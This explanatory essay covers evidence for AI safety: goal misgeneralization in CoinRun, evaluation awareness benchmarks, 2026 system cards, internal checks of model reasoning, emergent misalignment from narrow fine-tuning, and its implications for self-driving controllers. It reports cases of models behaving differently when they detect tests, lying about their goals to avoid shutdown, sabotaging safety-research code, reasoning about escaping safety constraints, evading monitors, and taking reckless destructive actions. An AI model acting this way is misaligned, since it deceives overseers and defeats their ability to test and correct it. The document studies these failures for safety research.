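A system can fail outside its tests without acting strategically. It may lose its competence, like a self-driving car that slides off the road the first time it drives in deep snow. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

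Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

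In training, the goals "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. No test with the coin at the end of each level could have shown which goal the agent had learned, however many levels it played.

Langosco and colleagues also define the failure mathematically, by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through a level. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward, which need not be the intended one. The other supposes that it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. If τ is the path, goal misgeneralization requires that the agent earns little of the intended reward and that, on average,

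p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path on the explanation that involves a reward, and p_device(τ) is its probability on the explanation that involves a fixed rule. An agent that gets stuck against a wall will usually fail this condition, because few goals would make that behaviour likely. One that runs expertly past the coin will usually meet it.

Similar failures occurred in other games. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent had learned to find a yellow line, and when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests and needed a key for each one. It had trained in mazes with fewer keys than chests, and when there were more keys than chests, it tended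 to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

More varied training greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels with the coin elsewhere, even though it received no information about rewards on those levels.

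The CoinRun agent was about as narrow as a system can be, so goal misgeneralization is not limited to general systems. The agent also wasn't deceptive. Its mistake became obvious as soon as someone moved the coin, so it resembles the ordinary faulty system in the Bayes example. A general system differs partly in the harm its competence can do. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. An agent that can only run right can't do much damage. The comparison is less clear for a driving controller, since a car that has lost its competence can kill someone.

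Developers also find it harder to know what to vary when they test a general system. The researchers knew that the coin and the end of the level had always appeared together, and they could separate them with a small change to the game. Developers of a driving system have many more such pairs to find, although the driving task limits the possibilities. A general system might learn to do whatever its supervisors approve of, which in training nearly always matches what is good for them. To separate the two, developers would need situations in which people approve of something harmful, and the developers would have to recognise the harm themselves.

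### Can models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do this. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as conversations with users and coding sessions. They showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a real need or measured the model's performance.

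Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall, while its Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest.

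The choice of questions and records affects these scores. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another and lower its score by as much as 0.08. Every model also rated records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of other models' work, so a poorly chosen mixture of records could change the ranking. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and devised a correction for the mixture of records, but the scores above don't include that correction.

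The study measured what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. It also assumed that they answer honestly. A model could hide its ability by pretending not to know, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

A score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes, but a deceptive system could pass nearly every test while being only moderately good at recognising them. It could treat anything doubtful as a test and misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was checking. This caution would also benefit developers, because the system would behave well in any real work that it mistook for a test.

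A safe model that understands its surroundings will often recognise a test, so recognising one is not a sign of bad intentions. Recognising a test can even make a model look less safe than it is, since a model that realises nobody will be hurt may act recklessly in a simulation.

### The system cards of 2026

AI companies report the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Li and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's stated evaluation awareness (saying that it is being tested) rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also report that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning about being tested in up to a third of its scheming runs.

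Several cards from 2026 combine better results with more doubt about what the results mean.

| Model | Company | Date | Behaviour in tests | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 2026 | Better than Opus 4.7 on most measures; much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported | Some worrying signs of evaluation awareness |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Roughly equal to Opus 4.8; still sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's goals | Significant awareness of tests and grading, which the model doesn't always state |
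| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures | States that it is being tested significantly more than earlier models did |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Its written reasoning is harder to monitor |

The result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In a later note on the card, the company warned that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. It named evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, as one reason. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

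It is hard to know how much of the improvement in these results comes from better models and how much from models that are better at noticing tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that the models Anthropic used as evaluators came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

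*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model's output had so often referred to being tested that the organisation considered its own tests unreliable.

Later events can also change a safety assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and said the company had judged the alignment risk from its more capable Claude Fable 5 to be very low. On 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The company learned about these risks partly from what its models did when the tests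 went wrong.

### The sceptics' reading

Some people who once repeated Bostrom's argument now think language models are evidence against it. These models are fairly general and mostly do what people ask. The sceptics see no sign that the models are cooperating to gain strength and strike later, so they conclude that the good behaviour is real.

Most present models are probably cooperative simply because training made them so. The misbehaviour that developers see gives this view some support. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, which looks more like excessive zeal than a long-term plan against the user. A moderately capable schemer would probably also make mistakes, and developers who read millions of records would have a good chance of catching some of them.

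Good behaviour by today's model is weaker evidence about a future system than about the model itself. In Bostrom's story, the early systems also behave well, some sincerely. A developer can reasonably trust today's model with a task and still want more than a record of good behaviour before giving a far more capable successor much greater freedom.

### Evidence from inside a system

Yudkowsky's argument is about outward behaviour over a short period. He accepts that developers might get better evidence by monitoring a system's reasoning and keeping a record it can't alter, so they catch the first intention to hide something before the system can act on it.

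Even an imperfect check of this kind could be more useful than many more behavioural tests. Suppose 1,000 bad systems and 9,000 safe ones have passed every test, and an internal check flags 80% of the bad systems and 5% of the safe ones. That leaves 200 bad systems and 8,550 safe ones unflagged. The chance that a system is bad, initially 10%, falls to 2.3% if it is unflagged and rises to 64% if it is flagged.

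Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this text is the easiest way to check them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The model sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors. Most of these findings come from tests where OpenAI gave the model such instructions, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary text. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond this written reasoning.

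Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network as it works. Heidari and colleagues did this with six models whose networks are publicly available. They compared each network's activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction that should separate the two situations. They then checked whether this direction could tell honesty-test questions apart from ordinary conversations. At the best layer of every model, it scored above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

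Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers from each model on the honesty test, and at least 93.9% of them showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. A developer who searched the answers for phrases such as "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most of whatever the signal represents. However, the signal may partly reflect differences in style and subject between honesty-test questions and ordinary conversations.

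Heidari and colleagues also changed the signal in some of the models. When they pushed it towards the "evaluator" side, the models more often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which similar changes affected behaviour that matters for safety. These results suggest a better test, in which developers suppress the signal and check whether the model behaves worse. If it behaves just as well, its earlier passes should count for more, though developers would need to be sure that they had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and not just its tendency to mention it.

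Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5 took reckless actions, its internal activity indicated that it was aware they were transgressive, which its behaviour alone couldn't have shown. This makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation and might lead developers to choose a different remedy.

It is hard to know how often such checks are wrong. Measuring the 80% and 5% in the example would require systems already known to be bad or safe, and few systems are known to be schemers. Karnofsky suggests training some on purpose, for instance by rewarding a system for writing code that looks harmless to an inspector but does something unexpected. A check that works on these might still miss a system that became deceptive in some other way. Even the CoinRun agent was hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of its network that chose its moves had learned a different goal from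 the part that estimated its future reward.

Bostrom warns that a sufficiently intelligent system might expect surveillance and disguise its thinking. Karnofsky considers this possible but thinks it would be quite a bit harder than disguising behaviour. Inspecting a system's thinking may therefore work best on systems that cannot yet hide it, which is a reason for developers to start well before they build a system beyond human ability.

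Outside evaluators usually can't inspect the most capable models because the companies keep the networks private. This is partly why Li and colleagues designed their benchmark around questions. To get internal evidence about such a model, a regulator would need access to its network or a way to check the developer's account of what is inside.

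## Whether a narrow task keeps a system narrow

A system with a single job may still have general abilities. A developer might give its system only one job to avoid the problems of general systems, since tests are more informative for a system that can do only one thing. A Go program stays narrow because it has never learned anything but Go. But many developers now train a general model for one job, and the model may keep much of what it already knew. An assistant that a delivery firm uses only to answer questions about parcels may still be able to write a computer program. Training it for that job can also change how it behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with parcels.

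### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The answers contained security holes that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about.

A general model that learned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice and false answers to factual questions, although its training examples were all about code. This is called emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

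Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they fine-tuned the model on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the usual questions. The researchers suspected that the implied intention made the difference, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes them for a security class.

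The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The lower figure is probably a better guide to how far the misalignment spreads. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 20% rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

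### Which training data cause it

Insecure code is not the only training data that has this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

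Misalignment can spread without written examples of bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave wrong answers higher scores, and misalignment spread again. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so most of the broader behaviour must have come from the model itself.

A few mistakes in a large data set may do little harm. Using 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were wrong, but for code it took 75%. Data from real people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes emergent misalignment from data that contain nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes in art and music.

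Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets in the same way, which made the results easier to compare. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice hasn't changed broadly if it just gives more bad medical advice. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so a developer who tracks only one score could miss an increase in deception that is offset by a decrease in another kind of bad behavior.

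Some reported effects may depend on details unrelated to whether the advice is good or bad. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers removed that difference, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and then aligned again.

### Why the damage spreads

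One explanation is that a general model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers.

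Nadaf looked for a similar pattern in a model before it was trained on bad behaviour. He showed the model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and when he added it to the original model, they rose as high as 45.4%. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the real pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. All the results come from a single medium-sized model.

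In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each test question resembled the fine-tuning data. Questions that were closer to the data tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted where misalignment would appear.

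*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can also learn only the narrow bad habit, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, so intuition about which habits will spread isn't very reliable.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but on each of these accounts the spread depends on what the general model already contained. A network trained only on Go can learn a bad opening, but it can't give bad medical advice. Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task doesn't offer the same protection, because the model has already learned about medicine, money and politics.

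### Remedies and hidden triggers

The effect seems easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the problem or hide it. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad behaviour spread beyond recipes, but appeared only with a cue from the training data.

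| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row uses the training data from Betley and colleagues' second control, which had seemed harmless because nobody had tried questions phrased like that data. Training on 10,000 good conversations clearly helped, since the rate afterward is much lower than the others. But a tester would still need about 730 answers with the right cue for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and might not think of the cue.

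Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model is then less likely to learn that behaviour as its default. This substantially reduces misalignment on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. Even harmless instructions, such as one telling the model to be truthful, sometimes brought the behaviour back. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning.

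Researchers have also tried restricting how fine-tuning changes the network. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several such methods, but Dubiński and colleagues say the best defence it tested was mixing in carefully chosen good examples, which may hide the problem in the same way.

A model with a hidden trigger resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less during emissions tests than on the road, but nobody designed the model's trigger. The model has learned to behave differently in different contexts, and it need not be concealing anything. A developer who knows what was in the fine-tuning data can look for such triggers by including pieces of that data in test questions.

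### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

The experiments above mostly used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a more ordinary cause, reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the developers intended. For example, a program can exit with a signal that means "success" before any test runs.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model hints about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses. It learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that it also learned to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues in test scenarios, though nobody had trained it to do so.

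The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one example in which someone asked the model about its goals. The model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to a shutdown, then settled on a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

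In another test, hackers offered to free the model if it planted a backdoor in a company's system. The model refused, and a developer who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass. But CyberScoop reports that the model reasoned that it was probably in training and would be punished for accepting, but that refusing might cost it a chance to remove its safety constraints.

Standard safety training based on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in programming work. Dubiński and colleagues put the remaining share at up to 70% on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better and reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Strict warnings against cheating increased the wider misbehaviour. A likely reason is that a model that cheats despite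 a warning also learns to disobey, while one that has permission learns only a programming trick. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting in training Claude.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. The cheating models became more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

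The researchers then tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a cheating model that hadn't been trained on the documents. So a developer can't safely use a model's stated views to predict how it will respond to later training.

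Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduced only some of it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Wang and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat, but no broad misalignment on their main test. A model that cheats on its programming tests will therefore not necessarily start sabotaging research. Anthropic's result is still worrying, because almost any large collection of programming tasks will contain some that a model can pass by cheating.

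### General models inside the car

Self-driving car companies have good reasons to use general models. For example, a model that has read about police work might guess what an officer wants during a traffic break, even if it has never encountered a traffic break.

Waymo built EMMA (2024), a research model for driving, on Gemini, Google's general model, and framed driving almost as a language task. EMMA receives camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent positions, and writes out the positions the car should move to next. Waymo found that it planned better when it first described the scene and its decision in words. But it could handle only a few images at a time and couldn't use lidar or radar.

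The foundation model that Waymo described in December 2025 gives the language model a smaller role. One part combines the sensor readings quickly, while a second part, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle on the road, the first part might find enough room to drive past, while the second can use general knowledge to recognise a reason to take another route. Another component uses both parts' output to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path.

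NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a path and a short explanation of what it is about to do and why. LINGO-2 (2024), from the British company Wayve, produces driving commands and a commentary, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. General knowledge enters these systems in different ways. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes systems where a language model only advises a separate driving policy from those where one model produces both the words and the plan. An engineer can switch off a language model that only advises and see how the car drives without it, but this is harder when the same network does both.

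A general model used in a car may have knowledge that driving doesn't require. The text it learned from includes descriptions of how companies train and test AI, how people respond to explanations, and what happens to products that fail. Fine-tuning the model on driving or shrinking it to fit on a car's computer may weaken some of this knowledge, but neither is guaranteed to remove it.

It isn't clear whether bad driving data could cause emergent misalignment. A company might fine-tune a general model on recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs, and the model might learn that breaking rules is normal. Wang and colleagues' results with car-maintenance advice make this worth testing. But their examples were written advice, and ordinary human data rarely caused the effect. The model might also learn to roll through stop signs without changing how it behaves outside driving.

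### Does the stated reason move the car?

If a controller explains its decisions in words, engineers may be able to catch a mistaken assumption before it causes a crash, but only if the explanation reflects how the controller made the decision. A model could choose its path from the images alone and then produce a plausible explanation afterward.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a study in which people judged the reasoning of a leading driving model. The study was inconclusive on whether better driving went with better reasoning. An explanation could sound plausible and still have little to do with the scene or with what the car did. The researchers then trained a second model to spot contradictions between the scene, the explanation and the car's actions, and used it to reward consistency. This made the explanations more consistent, and the driving held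 up better in unfamiliar situations. So a mismatch between a model's explanations and its driving may be partly a training problem that developers can fix.

If a controller writes "slowing for the cyclist" and slows down, the match doesn't show that the words caused the action. The October 2026 study that distinguished the two kinds of language-based system suggests how to find out more. Engineers can change the reasoning to say that the road is clear, leave the images alone, and see whether the path changes. They can also remove the cyclist from the images and run the model again. If it still slows down, the cyclist probably wasn't the reason.

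If someone edits a self-driving car's reasoning to say that the road is clear and the car still brakes for a visible cyclist, it is acting against its stated reasoning, but it is also driving safely. A company might reasonably prefer a controller that relies on its cameras over its stated reasoning, but it should then stop treating that reasoning as a reliable record of why the car acted.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes comparing the reasoning with the planned path while the car is driving. This could catch a mismatch, such as reasoning that concludes the car should yield and a path that goes ahead, but not a mistake that makes both wrong in the same way. The paper also notes that language models with a deliberately planted trigger can act on it while writing harmless-looking reasoning. The comparison is useful for catching errors but would be weak protection against a controller that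 had learned to deceive.

### Which conditions for deception change

One condition for deceptive alignment is that the system can model that training is selecting it. A controller built on a general model probably comes closer to meeting this condition. It might connect the slightly artificial look of a simulator with what it has read about AI training. It may also know enough about people and companies to represent what would happen if it failed a test, though it may never use this knowledge to plan its driving.

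The other conditions still seem to be missing, because the controller's planning and training cover only a few seconds or a single trip. Anthropic's experiment weakens this argument somewhat, because its model seems to have acquired broader goals from tasks that rewarded only passing tests. But that model wrote long chains of reasoning about itself as it worked, while a driving controller has only a fraction of a second to decide.

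Written explanations can also mislead people in a simpler way. If people reward explanations that sound convincing, training will favour convincing ones, whether or not they are true. This is the same problem as the robot hand that learned to block the camera. It can happen without any long-term plan, and developers can reduce it by rewarding explanations that correctly predict what the car does when the scene changes.

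### The case for staying narrow

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that people could have the benefits of superhuman AI without building a single general agent. Many separate services could each do a bounded task, such as designing a part, checking a proof or translating a document, and some could develop new services. Together they could do as wide a range of work as a general agent, but none would need goals beyond its own task.

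Drexler argues that broad knowledge can support a safe, bounded service. A good translator, for example, needs to know a lot about the world. Emergent misalignment complicates this, because broad knowledge also affects how a small training error spreads. Drexler's proposal still limits the damage, since a badly trained translator that can only return text has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with the same fault.

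The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued for narrow tools at a conference in Seoul in September 2026. According to Viet Nam News (2026), he said a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways that developers may not foresee. He gave protein folding as an example of a very capable and useful narrow tool. He said the trouble begins when a tool becomes an agent, especially one with access to someone's email, passwords and bank account.

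He also wants as little regulation as possible for narrow tools that people choose to use and that don't harm others. That fits a protein predictor well, but not a driverless car, which can injure a pedestrian who never chose to use it, so narrowness alone would be a poor reason for a legal exemption.

In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools may not remain just tools. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on that advice. A system that acts on its own is faster and cheaper, so customers and companies will tend to prefer it. Branwen also expects agents to become more capable, because a system that can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time can learn more from the same resources.

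Waymo's experience in the San Francisco power cut supports the economic part of his argument. A company whose cars are held up waiting for people's answers has an obvious reason to let the cars decide alone. But this is pressure to make a system more independent, which doesn't necessarily make it more general. There has been less pressure to make AlphaFold either more independent or more general, because scientists can use a predicted shape as it is.

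Whether driving controllers will also become more general depends largely on rare events. If handling them requires knowing what police officers, floods and burning cars are, general models will have a lasting advantage. If enough varied simulation can teach the right responses, a company could get most of the benefit from a network that was never trained on text. The driving policy trained only among copies of itself makes the second possibility credible, but it hasn't been tested in a real traffic break. A company could also use a general model to create difficult training scenes without putting that model in the car.

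### How to tell which kind of system it is

A developer should start with the training data, including the data behind any model the system was built from. A controller fine-tuned on a million hours of driving is still a general model in origin if it was first trained on internet text. A smaller network that learned from a general model's outputs is harder to classify. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers, at least when both began as the same model. So the developer needs to know what kind of model produced the training examples, even if every example was about driving.

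Memory affects whether a system could pursue anything beyond its present task. A driving controller that keeps only the last few seconds of images can't carry a plan from one trip to the next, but one that writes notes for later trips might. Driving records used to train the next version are also a form of memory, though a slower one.

The developer should also list everything the system's outputs can affect before a person or a fixed program checks them. If the network can only propose a path, and separate software checks that path before the wheels turn, the list is short. The system becomes a different one once someone lets it message passengers, search the web or change its own software, even if nobody has altered the network.

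Ability outside the task is the most direct sign, but it can be easy to miss. A controller that outputs only steering commands can't answer a question about chemistry, whatever its network contains. Engineers could attach a text output, fine-tune the model briefly on a few simple conversations, and then ask about subjects those conversations didn't cover. If the model can soon write a program or explain how car companies test their software, it almost certainly had that knowledge already. A network of the same size that has learned only driving would make a good comparison. The engineers should repeat the questions after each major round of training. Some questions should include street scenes and route instructions like those in the driving data, since a change in behaviour may appear only when a question resembles the job.

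## How severity and reversibility set the evidence needed

A company that finds a fault in its driving controller can correct the software in every car, but it can't undo the crashes the fault has already caused. The evidence a developer needs before release therefore depends on both how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do before someone corrects it. If a single failure could do enormous and permanent harm, nobody would get to learn from it, so the developer would need all the evidence before release.

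### When single decisions matter little

Paul Christiano describes a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions by the system cannot do serious lasting harm. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters in this setting, so developers hardly need to worry about distribution shift.

A program that sorts a firm's emails is roughly in this position. Suppose the firm opens an office abroad, and the program misfiles half the messages in the new language. Each mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Staff move the messages to the right place, the developers retrain the program on them, and errors become rare again after a week or two, without anyone having had to foresee the new language. The total harm is at most the harm of one bad decision multiplied by the number of decisions made before the retraining takes effect.

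Christiano's formal version uses the same two quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, supposing the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can use what happened in one case to train the system for later ones. Over T decisions, the system's total result should fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than about

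ρ × k × √T

apart from a constant. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the limit for a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. For 100 million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking because √T grows more slowly than T. But for only 10,000 decisions the limit is 10,000, which is what the system would lose if every decision were as bad as possible. The limit is informative only when T is much larger than k², so the system has to be in use for a long time compared with the delay.

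Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for learning problems in which the error has a single minimum that training can reach. Neural networks don't have this property, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Retraining also helps only if people can recognise a bad decision. Christiano accepts that a world where every decision is low-stakes could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. The chatbot that slowly makes its users less intelligent would do this kind of harm. So a low-stakes setting removes the worry about sudden failures in new situations, but developers still have to reward the right behaviour.

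The argument fails when one decision can be irreversible, because there may be no later decisions to average the loss over. If ρ is a million deaths, the limit is at least a million deaths, even for a system that would learn perfectly from its first mistake.

Deception matters here mostly because of its effect on k. Developers can't retrain a system on a mistake they haven't noticed, so a system that hides its mistakes lengthens the delay. One that could tamper with its training or take control from its operators might make the delay permanent. Christiano's setting therefore requires that no system can do these things quickly. A developer relying on this setting has to show that the corrections will work, not only that each action looks small.

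### Where driving falls

A self-driving car crash can be irreversible for the people involved, but it usually harms only a few, and the operator or a regulator can then take the fleet off the road. This seems to be why most people accept that the companies learn partly from failures on public roads. They also expect the companies to prevent the obvious failures first, apparently because a crash can permanently harm pedestrians who never agreed to supply training data.

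The severity of a mistake also depends on how many cars a single decision affects. A decision to steer round a parked van affects one car directly, while a decision to send out a software update might affect 4,000. An update that made them all brake hard at the same moment could injure hundreds of people before anyone reacted. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the update to 1% of the cars first, which catches common faults quickly but rare ones very slowly. If the whole fleet drives 5 million miles a week, 1% of it drives 50,000, and a fault that injures one person per 10 million miles would take nearly four years, on average, to injure anyone.

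### A worked comparison

Suppose this fleet has such a fault and its operator takes four weeks to find and correct it. The cars drive 20 million miles in that time, so the expected harm is two injuries.

Suppose another company is about to release a system that could cause a disaster that kills a million people and can't be corrected once it starts. To keep the expected loss to two people, the probability of that disaster must be no more than two in a million. The company would need about 1.5 million independent trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, by the same formula that gave 300 approved trips for a probability of one in a hundred.

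| People a failure could kill, with no correction | Highest probability that keeps the expected loss at two | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 100 | About 150 |
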